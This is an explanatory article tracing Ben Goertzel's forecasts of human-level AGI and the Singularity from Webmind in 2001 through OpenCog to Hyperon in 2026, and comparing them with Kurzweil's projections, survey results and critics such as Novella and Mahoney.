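# Ben Goertzel's forecasts of human-level AGI and a Singularity

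## Goertzel, the idea of AGI, and his first dated forecast (1997 to 2001)

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, expects machines to match overall human ability around 2029, perhaps as early as 2027, and to go well beyond any human within about a year of that. In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he gave both figures and said the first date might slip to 2032 or so.

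Goertzel trained as a mathematician and taught at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before he went into business. In 1997 he began work on Webmind, a start-up that aimed to write a thinking program. He later chaired Novamente, an AI software company. In 2008 he began OpenCog, an open-source cognitive architecture (a design that joins several kinds of learning, memory and reasoning in one system), whose successor is called Hyperon. He now leads SingularityNET, a platform for running AI across many computers with no central owner. He also started the annual AGI conferences, which grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), he said that a main aim of this community-building was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. This matters for his forecasts because he has usually made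 them while trying to build AGI and raise money for it.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and act across many kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared it for. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a self-driving system, is intelligent only within its own domain, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* explains. Goertzel forecasts when human-level AGI will arrive, meaning AGI whose overall ability roughly matches a person's. There is no agreed test for it. The lack of one has become more awkward with large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks at the core of systems such as GPT and Claude, because they handle many unrelated tasks but that doesn't settle whether they count.

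Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. The usual argument for expecting it goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, which Gizmodo quotes. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. The Singularity is the point at which such self-improvement makes change too fast for people to follow or predict. "Takeoff" means both the transition from human-level AGI to superintelligence and the time it takes.

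Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the name "AGI" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on the military dangers of new technology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military job. He added that they need not be conscious. The phrase did not spread from his paper.

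The term "AGI" spread from a book title. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, a Brazilian engineer from Webmind, were editing a collection on ambitious AI projects and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI", their working title. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. The headline of TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’* credits him with coining the term, as others often do, but in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) Goertzel answers "not quite!" He does take credit for spreading it.

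He also pointed out in 2011 that "general" is a matter of degree, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. When he started Webmind, he took intelligence to be "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", as he recalled in Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*. This definition concerns only behaviour, not how a system works inside, and it doesn't specify how complex the goals must be, how many a system must achieve, or how well. Goertzel accepted this. He had no IQ test for his program, thought the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for human in typed conversation) useless as a guide to development, and called it "ultimately a subjective decision" whether Webmind's goals were complex enough for it to count as intelligent. A forecast of "human-competitive" AI built on this definition therefore has a date but no test of success that a sceptic would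 have to accept.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Goertzel now gives the same date as Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor, who in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. Kurzweil repeated both forecasts in 2024. He uses "the Singularity" to mean people merging with AI and multiplying their intelligence millions of times over, which is more specific than runaway change.

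Both dates rest on the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book appeared, a doubling roughly every 16 or 17 months. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how he got from such trends to 2045 in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). By the early 2030s, he reckoned, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That would buy the equivalent of a billion thousand-dollar machines, adding 10²⁶ computations per second of capacity each year, which is about what Kurzweil estimated for all living human brains combined. He placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when, by his estimate, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so one year's production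 would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The 2029 date comes from applying the same trend to one brain. Dividing 10²⁶ by the six or seven billion people then alive gives a little over 10¹⁶ each, and a thousand-dollar computer should reach that figure some years before it reaches 10¹⁷. Kurzweil's milestone for 2029 was a computer passing the Turing test.

Kurzweil knew that hardware was not enough. He argued that engineers would understand the brain well enough in time to copy its methods, because brain scanners and databases of brain models were improving exponentially, with resolution doubling every year. AI Impacts found this the weak step in his argument, because he never converted progress in understanding the brain into years or compared it with progress in hardware. The group also saw no reason to date the Singularity to when machines exceed human capacity a billionfold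 rather than to when they match it, a decade or so earlier. Goertzel accepts Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI but has long thought 2045 too late for the Singularity.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Kurzweil's dates are unconditional. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 does not depend on governments paying for it. As Goertzel remarked to Shapira, Kurzweil's curves already had people's willingness to invest in new technology "baked in", so anyone can check the forecast by seeing whether an AI has passed an agreed test by 2029.

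A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met. "We can finish in two years if someone funds us" is a claim about what happens in the world where the money arrives. If it never arrives, the forecaster has been neither right nor wrong about the two years. Such a forecast can be perfectly honest and useful, particularly to an investor, but it gives much less information about when the event will happen. For that a reader has to combine two probabilities:

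P(success by the date) = P(funded) × P(success by the date, if funded) + P(not funded) × P(success by the date, if not funded)

If a team has a 10 percent chance of getting funding, an 80 percent chance of finishing on time with it, and no chance without it, then its overall chance of finishing on time is 8 percent. Someone who hears only "two years" will badly overestimate that chance.

### The forecast of April 2001

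Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001 because of the collapse in technology shares. Goertzel's essay on the project is dated April 2001, but one passage refers to the two months since the company closed, so he must have revised it around June. He wrote that the core team could complete a first version within 9 to 24 months if it found new funding. This program would know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience. He thought it would be "significantly stupider than humans overall" but better than them in particular fields. Within a couple of years of its release, he wrote, there "may be" a version competitive with humans in overall intelligence, and within a few more years there would "probably" be a dramatically smarter one running on much better hardware.

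Goertzel gave intervals rather than calendar dates. The dates in the table assume a start in April 2001, with "a couple" meaning two years and "a few" meaning three. The table also shows how the dates would change if the money came a year late.

| Stage | Goertzel's interval | Funded in April 2001 | Funded in April 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 9 to 24 months after funding | January 2002 to April 2003 | January 2003 to April 2004 |
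| Competitive with humans | a couple of years later | about 2004 to 2005 | about 2005 to 2006 |
| Dramatically smarter | a few years after that | about 2007 to 2008 | about 2008 to 2009 |

Goertzel's dates counted from when an investor funded the work, so without an investor none of them could be missed. He didn't specify how much funding was needed. The closest he came to naming a year was 2002, when he expected the program to hold its first moderately intelligent conversations, but this also depended on the money coming quickly, before the people who understood the system dispersed.

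To get beyond human level, the team would first build a fairly intelligent program and teach it programming and algorithms. The program would practise by writing and improving simple software, and once it had enough experience, it would start improving its own code. A "hard takeoff" would then begin, with each improvement making the next one easier. Goertzel expected this to take "a few years, not minutes", which is slower than the six to twelve months he gives today.

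In the same essay, he made one prediction that was not conditional on funding. He bet that within ten years, AI programs acting for companies, websites and governments would fuse the internet into a single intelligent system, and the traditional economy would be "dead", with buyers and sellers dealing directly and almost every middleman gone. The traditional economy still existed in 2011.

### Why he thought Webmind was nearly finished

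Webmind grew out of the psynet model, a theory Goertzel had developed as an academic. It treats a mind as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in the world and in one another, and that create, change and destroy other agents. The software stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Some processes spread attention through the network, while others drew uncertain logical inferences or evolved new procedures by simulated natural selection. The system deleted whatever proved useless. Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from all these processes running together.

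The result was to start as an infant, "Baby Webmind", living in a world of computer files. It would talk to its teachers through a chat window with buttons for reward and punishment, and would understand human language by analogy with its own experience. For example, if told about someone moving house, it would think of moving a file from one directory to another.

By the end of 2000 Goertzel believed the hard thinking was over. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a second essay on the bankruptcy, gives his reasons. The team had stopped needing new kinds of agent and was reducing their number. It could explain how the design dealt with each aspect of the mind in any psychology or cognitive science textbook. It had written most of the code, more than 750,000 lines. He called the machine three-quarters finished and compared his engineers to rocket builders with only the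 nosecone left to attach.

That confidence rested on how much the design covered, with very little evidence of how the finished system behaved. Version 0.5, completed at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the parts together. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to begin teaching it, and it had hundreds of interacting settings that the team could not tune because each experiment took too long. Goertzel conceded that, for the same reason, they had not tested all the processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. The design relied on general intelligence emerging from the combination of these parts, but nobody had yet seen whether it would, and a faster version might have shown that it did not.

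One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of the program's thought process in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language, and Goertzel expected the redesign to make the program several orders of magnitude faster. He also argued, reasonably, that the team had needed the dead ends to learn what those 5,000 lines should be.

Webmind's own history already gave some reason in 2001 to doubt the 9 to 24 months, even for a team with an investor. The company had been funded, if precariously, for about three years. At its peak it employed 130 people, and about 50 scientists and engineers worked on the AI. In 1999 the modules began to work together and the team thought real intelligence was very close, but the code became too complex and they rewrote the core from scratch. At the end of 2000 they were, in Goertzel's words, "almost there" again, and then came version 0.5.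 Funding had kept the work going both times, but it had not brought the project any closer to finishing on schedule.

The investor did not appear in time to save the company. An overseas media firm withdrew after eight months of negotiation, and much of a replacement round fell through when a scandal touched one of the backers. The New Zealand office left to build and sell its own version of Webmind's text-sorting software, while a handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the AI without pay. Goertzel still hoped to find a visionary backer. He wrote that without one they would finish the machine in their spare time, but he gave no date for that case. He also saw a serious risk of becoming "the Charles Babbage of AI", after the Victorian who designed a computer he could never complete. No first version of the kind he had described appeared by April 2003, and no program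 competitive with humans appeared by 2005. In 2013, when he chaired both Novamente and the OpenCog Foundation, he told Muehlhauser that AGI had not yet had a dramatic success.

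## Forecasts that depended on money and effort (2006 to 2022)

Five years after Webmind closed, Goertzel began telling audiences that the Singularity could be ten years away. He wrote the talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)" for TransVision 2006, a transhumanist conference, and repeated it later. His text dates the talk to both 2006 and 2007, so the ten years would have ended in 2016 or 2017.

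He based the case on two stories. In 1939 George Dantzig, then a graduate student, arrived late to a statistics class, copied two well-known unsolved problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking they were homework. Goertzel argued that people may fail at something mainly because they assume it is out of reach. He also cited the Manhattan Project, in which the US government made the atomic bomb a priority and physicists built one within a few years. He thought a similarly concentrated effort could bring the Singularity much closer.

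Both stories concern problems that turned out to be solvable with the tools available at the time. The Manhattan Project's physicists also knew about nuclear fission before they started and had a working chain reaction by the end of 1942. Nobody in AI had a comparable result in 2006, so it was much harder to say what a crash programme would speed up.

Goertzel asked for enough money to support a dozen or so of the right people, nothing like the Manhattan Project's budget. He thought this would do because, of the technologies that might lead to a Singularity, AI needed the least physical experimentation, since programmers can do most of the work on existing computers. His ten-year forecast described what a small group could do if somebody paid for it, whereas Kurzweil reached his date of 2045 by extrapolating from existing trends.

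In another talk, published early in 2007, Goertzel (2007) gave different dates for different methods. He thought that copying the brain, Kurzweil's route, would take until around 2040 because nobody understood higher-level thought well enough to imitate it. He thought computer scientists designing their own algorithms could get there much sooner, and proposed 2020 if there was a concerted effort to fund the field. He said he had no time to explain his reasoning, but that "Twenty, twenty has a nice ring to it". He said his own Novamente system might do it in five years, or by about 2012, with enough money and some luck. He also warned that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't say how long the next version of Windows would take.

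Novamente was a long way from human-level AGI at the time. It had been a spare-time project since 2001, three people had only recently begun working on it full time, and Goertzel estimated that the implementation was perhaps 40 percent complete. The software controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world, where a human teacher played fetch with it and hid objects to see whether it remembered they still existed.

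The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel told the 2009 Singularity Summit he had seven years left, with the caveat that his earlier figure of ten years had applied only "if we really tried". He ended by asking for money and C++ programmers. The countdown doesn't quite fit the condition, because if the ten years began only when the serious effort did, and nobody had yet funded that effort, ten years still remained.

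### What researchers at AGI-09 expected

In March 2009 Goertzel helped survey 21 people at AGI-09, that year's meeting of the conference series he had started, about when human-level AI might arrive (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI*). Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

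The survey asked when AI would pass four milestones: the Turing test, the problem-solving of a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), Nobel-quality science, and superhuman intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median estimates for the Turing test as a 10 percent chance by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones but disagreed about the order of those three. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine passing the test would have to hide its superior abilities.

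These dates were early for their time. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41 percent of the academics polled thought it would take more than 50 years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. AI Impacts notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably much more optimistic than most, but the median respondent at one gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, the year Goertzel had proposed for "powerful AGI".

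That comparison is a little unfair to Goertzel because his date assumed extra money. But the survey respondents also had to imagine $100 billion a year going into AGI research (a typo turned this into $1 billion for some of them), and their dates moved by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow progress because researchers would spend their time on fundraising and administration. Others expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, or thought funders would back the wrong approach, as they had in Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere because the respondents would gain most from the funding.

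*How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version of the study, reports that respondents were most sceptical about concentrating money on a few approaches. Several wanted modest grants for many different groups. Goertzel could have received one of these grants, and his belief in a small team fits well with their belief in a few capable researchers. But the survey didn't support the idea that lack of money was the main obstacle to AGI.

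### Twenty-five million dollars for a toddler

By October 2010 Goertzel had estimated what it would cost to build his CogPrime design using the OpenCog software. He and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on the design. His blog post *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) budgeted for ten AI programmers, five more to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five people for robotics and five to build a virtual world. Managers, testers and support staff brought the team to 33. At an average of $130,000 each, salaries would be about $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover an office and hardware, which made $25 million over five years. If the team worked in Brazil or China, the total could fall to about $10 million.

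The money was meant to pay for an "AGI toddler", a virtual or robotic child that could, for example, respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel's best guess was that this would take five years, but he allowed for anything from three to eight. He gave no budget or schedule for turning the toddler into an adult. When a reader asked, he replied only that this might not take "a hell of a lot longer".

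Goertzel was confident in the design, which he had been refining since about 1996, and thought existing computers were powerful enough. Several research problems remained, each about the size of a PhD thesis, but he believed he could tell a tractable problem from a hopeless one. He wrote that, according to the theory and practice of the time, all the parts were "very likely to work roughly as expected", and that if they did, the whole system should reach human level.

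This last step is weaker than it looks, because a plan can be likely to fail even when each part is likely to work. Suppose, for illustration, that the design depends on ten unsolved problems, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working out. The chance that all ten work out is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. This calculation leaves out the risk that the parts fail to work together, which nobody had been able to test properly at Webmind.

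Goertzel understood why investors hesitated. A local university's AI expert would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. In Kurzweil's book they would find a forecast of 2029, which gave them no reason to worry about it before about 2025. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to change people's minds about AGI as the Soviet satellite had about space. But he couldn't build the demonstration without the money it was meant to raise.

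### The OpenCog roadmap

The OpenCog developers also published a roadmap for 2011 to 2023. They planned to take the system through developmental stages, reach "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019 to 2021, and move on to self-improvement in 2021 to 2023. This roughly matches the 2010 budget. If the money had arrived immediately, a toddler-level system that took five years to build would have been ready around 2015, leaving four to six years to reach human level.

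On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, a reader soon objected to the roadmap. Kruel, in *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, had asked Goertzel what he would do with $100,000 that he had to give away, and Goertzel chose OpenCog. In the discussion that followed, the reader argued that the project was making an extraordinary claim by saying it could build AGI within a decade, and that it should have extraordinary evidence.

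An OpenCog developer in Hong Kong answered that papers, talks and summer-school material supported the claim that the design would work. This material combined intuitive arguments, mathematics and some experimental results, though he accepted that it was not a proof. He defended the claim that a team could build the design within a decade by saying that it needed no major conceptual breakthrough and could run on existing hardware. But he added that the work might take years more or years less, depending on funding, the project's efficiency and how much other researchers solved in the meantime. He thought it unlikely to need more than about 20 years with adequate funding.

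The roadmap's dates were also conditional, although the milestones alone did not show this. Another 20 years would put human-level AGI in the early 2030s at the latest, but only if the money came at the start. One participant in the discussion gave the roadmap's date about a 12 percent chance and called it ambitious rather than extraordinary, which seems fair for a forecast with those odds, although such a forecast is very different from a plan.

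According to LittleSis, a database of connections between organisations and influential people, a Hong Kong government-backed grant paid for six programmers to work on OpenCog in 2013 and 2014, with an emphasis on toy robots. Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University led the grant. *From here to AGI*, a paper by Goertzel and Yu, outlined another route to human-level AGI and proposed building early applications in several areas at once, including video games. It described the field's more complex cognitive architectures as still "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

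### From ten years to decades, and a new company

In 2014 Goertzel titled a collection of essays *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, almost the same title as his 2006 talk. His estimate was still ten years, eight years after the talk, which is consistent with the earlier forecast if, as he believed, nobody had really tried yet.

He sounded more cautious around the time of his next book, *The AGI Revolution* (2016). Its publisher predicted a Singularity "quite likely within our lifetimes" but gave no year. In a Big Think video, Goertzel said the path to the first human-level AGI would be laborious. He didn't expect it to take centuries, "but it may be decades rather than years". The OpenCog roadmap had put human-level AGI only three to five years after the book. In the video he was discussing the whole field and set no funding condition, which may account for much of the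 difference.

He expected rapid progress after that. A human-level AGI could rewrite its own mind, as in his 2001 account, and make thousands of copies of itself, some smarter than the original. He thought its intelligence might then increase "literally day by day". This is consistent with the few years he had allowed for a hard takeoff in 2001, since a process that lasts years can still make visible progress every day, but he had clearly moved towards the faster end of that range.

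Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017, and by early 2019 its AI team was doing a fair amount of OpenCog's development, including work to make the software run at larger scale. He had many other commitments during these years. *Goertzel CV May 2021* lists him as chief scientist of the Hong Kong investment firm Aidyia from 2011 to 2015 and of Hanson Robotics from 2014 to 2019.

### Would the money have been enough?

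In February 2019, at the start of the roadmap's window for human-level AGI, the programmer Matt Mahoney posted a blunt assessment of OpenCog to an AGI mailing list. He wrote that the vision system and the program-evolving component had never run on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems. The language component was brittle because it relied on hand-written rules, he wrote, and it had no good way to learn from ordinary text. He also said that the shared memory meant to connect the components scaled poorly across machines, that the developers had never integrated the parts, and that investors and developers had lost interest. Mahoney and Goertzel disagreed about what the failure meant (Mahoney and Goertzel, 2019, *The future of AGI*).

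Goertzel conceded that he had attracted less funding and made slower progress than he had hoped. He still believed that "the basic architecture and underlying ideas remain sound". He pointed out that neural networks had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and 1970s, and succeeded once the money and hardware became available.

The comparison with neural networks shows that an idea can fail for decades and still be right. Many other ideas failed in the same period and never succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show whether OpenCog is right. It also conflicts with Goertzel's earlier forecasts. He said in 2010 that the necessary computers existed, but if OpenCog was like neural networks in 1970, they did not exist yet, and $25 million in 2010 would not have been enough.

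They also disagreed about how much intelligence a machine would need for self-improvement, the last stage on the roadmap, though neither had a way to measure it. Mahoney argued that the machine would need the intelligence of all human civilisation, which he put at seven billion times one person's. Goertzel called this an upper bound and thought that a system designed for the purpose could need far less.

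In a 2020 interview, Goertzel again blamed the missed roadmap on a lack of funding and said AGI was possible for about $25 million. Ten years earlier, he had given the same figure for a toddler-level system alone. Better hardware and software might have lowered the cost, but nobody had built the toddler-level system in the meantime to show that his estimate was reliable.

The funding explanation has considerable support. Goertzel asked for 33 people and had three full-time staff in 2007, a handful in 2010 and six on the Hong Kong grant. Novamente's customers, who included the US National Institutes of Health and Army intelligence, paid for narrow tools to find patterns in data or analyse language, and none wanted to pay for a thinking machine. Goertzel said this work also determined which parts of the design the programmers built, and these were often not the parts most useful for AGI. In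 both 2007 and 2010, he estimated that about 40 percent of the design had been implemented. He cautioned that the figure depends on how it is measured, but it suggests that the project had mostly stalled for lack of staff.

The best evidence on whether a fully staffed project would have succeeded comes from Webmind. Goertzel recalled in 2010 that Webmind had a research team of 45 working on an earlier form of the same design between 1998 and 2001. If the team was at full size for three years, that is 135 person-years of work, compared with 165 in the plan for 33 people over five years. Webmind's computers were slower, and he said the team had learned a lot about what not to do, so a second attempt should have gone better. Still, he had already run a project close to the scale he was asking for, and it had not produced a toddler-level AI.

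Goertzel put so much weight on an early demonstration because an investor could settle the question only by seeing a working system, not by reading the design. He had expected to have a convincing demonstration by 2020, but in the interview that year he moved the date to 2025.

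## The forecast of AGI by 2027 to 2030 and a rapid Singularity (2023 to 2026)

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies and governments began spending on AI at a scale Goertzel had urged for years. He told Shapira that humanity was now really trying to build AGI, and since then he has not made his forecasts conditional on funding.

### The dates he has given

In *AGI in 3 to 8 years* (February 2024), the podcaster John Koetsier asked Goertzel when AGI would arrive. Goertzel answered "three to eight years", and said he meant machines with "the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day".

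Goertzel repeated the range on 1 March 2024, in his closing remarks at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. He said that "nobody has a solid knowledge of when we're going to get there".

Goertzel gave TechRadar a narrower range, "within, let's say, three to five years". The interview dates from autumn 2024, since the article includes photographs from that year's TOKEN2049 conference in Singapore and a call for developers to apply for grants before 1 December.

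He gave three more estimates in 2026. In January, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess and called AGI within the year "possible, not probable". In early May, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that AGI could come "as soon as 12-18 months from now" but could easily take 36 to 48 months. He settled on 2029 in his debate with Shapira, which came out on 19 May, according to Play Podcasts.

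| Date | What he said | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2024 | "three to eight years" | 2027 to 2032, most likely 2029 or 2030 |
| Autumn 2024 | "three to five years" | late 2027 to late 2029 |
| January 2026 | "2027-28" | 2027 or 2028 |
| Early May 2026 | 12 to 18 months, or easily 36 to 48 | mid to late 2027, or mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| 19 May 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027 to 2032, most likely 2029 |

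These forecasts are much steadier than those he made before 2020. His best guess moved forward a year or so in January 2026 and had moved back by May. The shortest estimate, 12 to 18 months, comes from a post seeking investors and senior staff for OpenBGI, his new organisation for open-source AGI. The post presents that period as the "window" in which they should act.

It is still unclear what would count as AGI. In a 2023 talk, Goertzel said he had come to think that AGI needs no crisp definition and may be "multi-dimensional and somewhat nebulous". The AGI Society, which he leads, said in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) that there is no generally accepted test for it.

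### How 2027 became the headline

Most people who heard about the Panama talk heard a different forecast from the one Goertzel gave. Live Science put the earliest year of his range in its headline and gave the likelier years, 2029 or 2030, only in the text. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, also gave those years in the text, but as the date for "human-level or superhuman AI", which merged two milestones that Goertzel had kept separate. The National Pulse's *Artificial Superintelligence Expected by 2027* replaced "could" with "expected" and stated that 2027 had superseded the later dates.

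Goertzel had said in Panama that radically superhuman AGI might follow "within a few years" of human-level AGI. If human-level AGI came in 2027, the start of his range, superintelligence would arrive around 2030. The headlines therefore gave his most optimistic date for human-level AGI as the date for superintelligence. Similarly, when he predicted in February 2026 that AI would overtake people at high-level market strategy in about two years, the headline of CoinDesk's *The human brain's edge is fading* (2026) said that AI could outthink "us" by then.

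### His reasons for 2029

In Panama Goertzel cited "three lines of converging evidence": Kurzweil's projections, the recent progress of LLMs and his own work on Hyperon.

Goertzel takes the hardware trend from Kurzweil. IFLScience quotes Goertzel as expecting a single computer to have roughly the computing power of a human brain by 2029 or 2030. Kurzweil assumed that software would then catch up. Goertzel's version of this assumption is a little stronger, because it doesn't depend on copying the brain. He told Shapira that better computers let researchers experiment with many kinds of AI software, and that either bigger LLMs or a combination of methods could lead to human-level AGI.

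Goertzel values LLMs partly because they have "woken up so much of the world to the potential of AI", as he said in Panama. Most of the new money goes to neural networks, but he told Koetsier that people working on other methods were also finding it far easier to raise funds and hire staff than before ChatGPT.

Goertzel is confident in Hyperon because he believes the missing ideas already exist. He thinks logical reasoning systems, which date from the 1960s, and evolutionary systems, which date from the 1970s, can do what LLMs do badly, so the remaining job is to combine them. He said much the same about Webmind in 2001 and OpenCog in 2010, but neither project got its parts working together well enough to show whether he was right.

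The three lines of evidence also overlap. If Kurzweil's curves already included investment, as Goertzel believes, then the spending after ChatGPT was part of the forecast. It is a sign that the world is still on Kurzweil's schedule, but it isn't a separate reason to expect AGI by 2029.

The neurologist and science writer Steven Novella (2024), in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?*, objected to the whole method a week after the talk. He argued that exponential growth in one technology at one time is not a general law, since airliners are no faster than they were fifty years ago and the hydrogen economy never arrived. Each technology needs its own analysis, which holds only for a certain time. He thought Kurzweil's curves and the progress of LLMs were the same argument. His own guess for AGI was 20 to 30 years, or 2044 to 2054.

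Novella also criticized Goertzel's remark that he "could be wrong" and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something", calling it a "pretty damning admission". That seems harsh, since a forecaster who ruled out unknown obstacles would deserve less trust.

The best reply to his main point is that computing does have the separate record he asks for, since its price has fallen exponentially for decades. His hunch that such dates are far too optimistic has also been a poor rule of thumb lately. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the general public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months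 would have done well. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and Todd scored forecasts of particular capabilities, which are easier to score than a forecast of AGI.

### Did he always agree with Kurzweil?

Goertzel told Shapira that when Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, he was "with him on the 2029 thing" and disagreed only about how long the Singularity would take after that. But in the following years, he gave dates of 2016 or 2017 in the "ten years" talk, 2020 in another talk, and 2019 to 2021 in the OpenCog roadmap.

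Goertzel probably expected to beat 2029, and accepted it after his own dates had passed. He could consistently have believed in both 2029 and his own dates, since only his assumed a special effort. But in 2007 he expected Kurzweil's own method to take until around 2040, and in 2016, when 2029 was 13 years away, he said that human-level AGI might take decades.

### His changing view of LLMs

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Goertzel held that it was not on the path to AGI and that scaling up such methods would not lead to it. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (October 2023), Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues still ruled out reaching human level with LLMs "or anything centered on these".

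By early 2024, Goertzel saw a partial role for transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs. He told Koetsier that they might make up 20 percent of an eventual AGI, "not 90%" but also "not 1%". He described LLMs as narrow systems that look general because their training covers most of what people have written, though they can't go far beyond it. He had assumed that only AGI could have a very broad economic effect, but to his surprise he now thought that LLMs might make 80 to 95 percent of jobs obsolete without it, since most work repeats what somebody has done before.

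He was impressed again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* quotes an essay in which he called it "a remarkable technical achievement" that improved his own prose and helped with mathematics. In the same essay, he judged LLMs "vastly inferior to a one year old human child" in the basic aspects of open-ended thought. He described an LLM to Shapira as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that could plug into an AGI's main thinking process.

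His position has changed more in practice than these descriptions suggest. In 2024 he said that AGI did not need LLMs at all. Two years later, he called a system that contained an LLM the "first inkling of a practical breakthrough" in his project, and he thought that the final step to human level would probably require a better LLM as well.

He has not changed his mind about scaling. In a May 2026 post, he wrote that ten times more training compute now improved benchmark results only about twofold, which he took as a sign that the approach was nearing its limits. Todd took a different view that October, arguing that training on text, reinforcement learning (training by reward), longer reasoning and better agent software had all kept producing gains.

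### What he wants Hyperon to add

Goertzel thinks LLMs lack four things. The first is grounding, a connection between what a system says and what it has observed. He thinks LLMs make things up largely because they lack it. Developers already supply some grounding by linking an LLM to a program that runs its code or checks its proofs. In Hyperon, a component called Probabilistic Logic Networks would do this more generally. It reasons in explicit steps from stated premises, each with a degree of certainty, and can use measurements as well as text. For example, a business assistant could derive its answer from a company's sales records in steps that someone could inspect.

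LLMs also have poor long-term memory of events and facts. Commercial assistants compensate by storing old conversations and retrieving passages that seem relevant. Hyperon keeps everything in the Atomspace, a network whose links can connect any number of items, including other links. Hyperon can therefore record what it did, why, and how that affected a later decision, and it can reason over the same network.

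Continual learning is harder to add. Developers train an LLM and then freeze its internal settings (its "weights") before releasing it, so it can use new information within a conversation but doesn't permanently learn from it. If they keep training it on new material, it tends to lose old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel blames backpropagation, the standard training method, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through every layer to correct it. His team is developing software called FabricPC for an alternative, predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and corrects its own errors locally. He hopes this will let an LLM's weights change safely while it is in use. He has proposed starting with an existing LLM and using predictive coding only for the later stage of training by reward.

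Goertzel relies on evolutionary learning for creativity. A program generates many candidates, mutates and combines the best ones, and repeats the process, which can produce designs that are in no training set. He used it to make music and images in the 1990s. He told Shapira that LLMs only recombine their training material "in a shallow way", and that AI companies don't work on the problem because they can make money without solving it. His criticism of LLMs' creativity is the most doubtful of the four, given that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

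The design also includes an attention system that divides computing power among the processes. MeTTa, a programming language made for the project, lets programs inspect and rewrite themselves.

There is still little evidence that all this works together. When Goertzel cited Hyperon in Panama, the software was an unfinished rewrite of OpenCog. In May 2026 he said that three years of work had produced infrastructure that "now basically works", and that his team was only now moving decades of prototypes onto it. Novella found the idea of combining specialised systems the most convincing part of Goertzel's case, since the brain does this too. But he pointed out that nobody knows whether joining narrow systems produces general intelligence or just "a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel".

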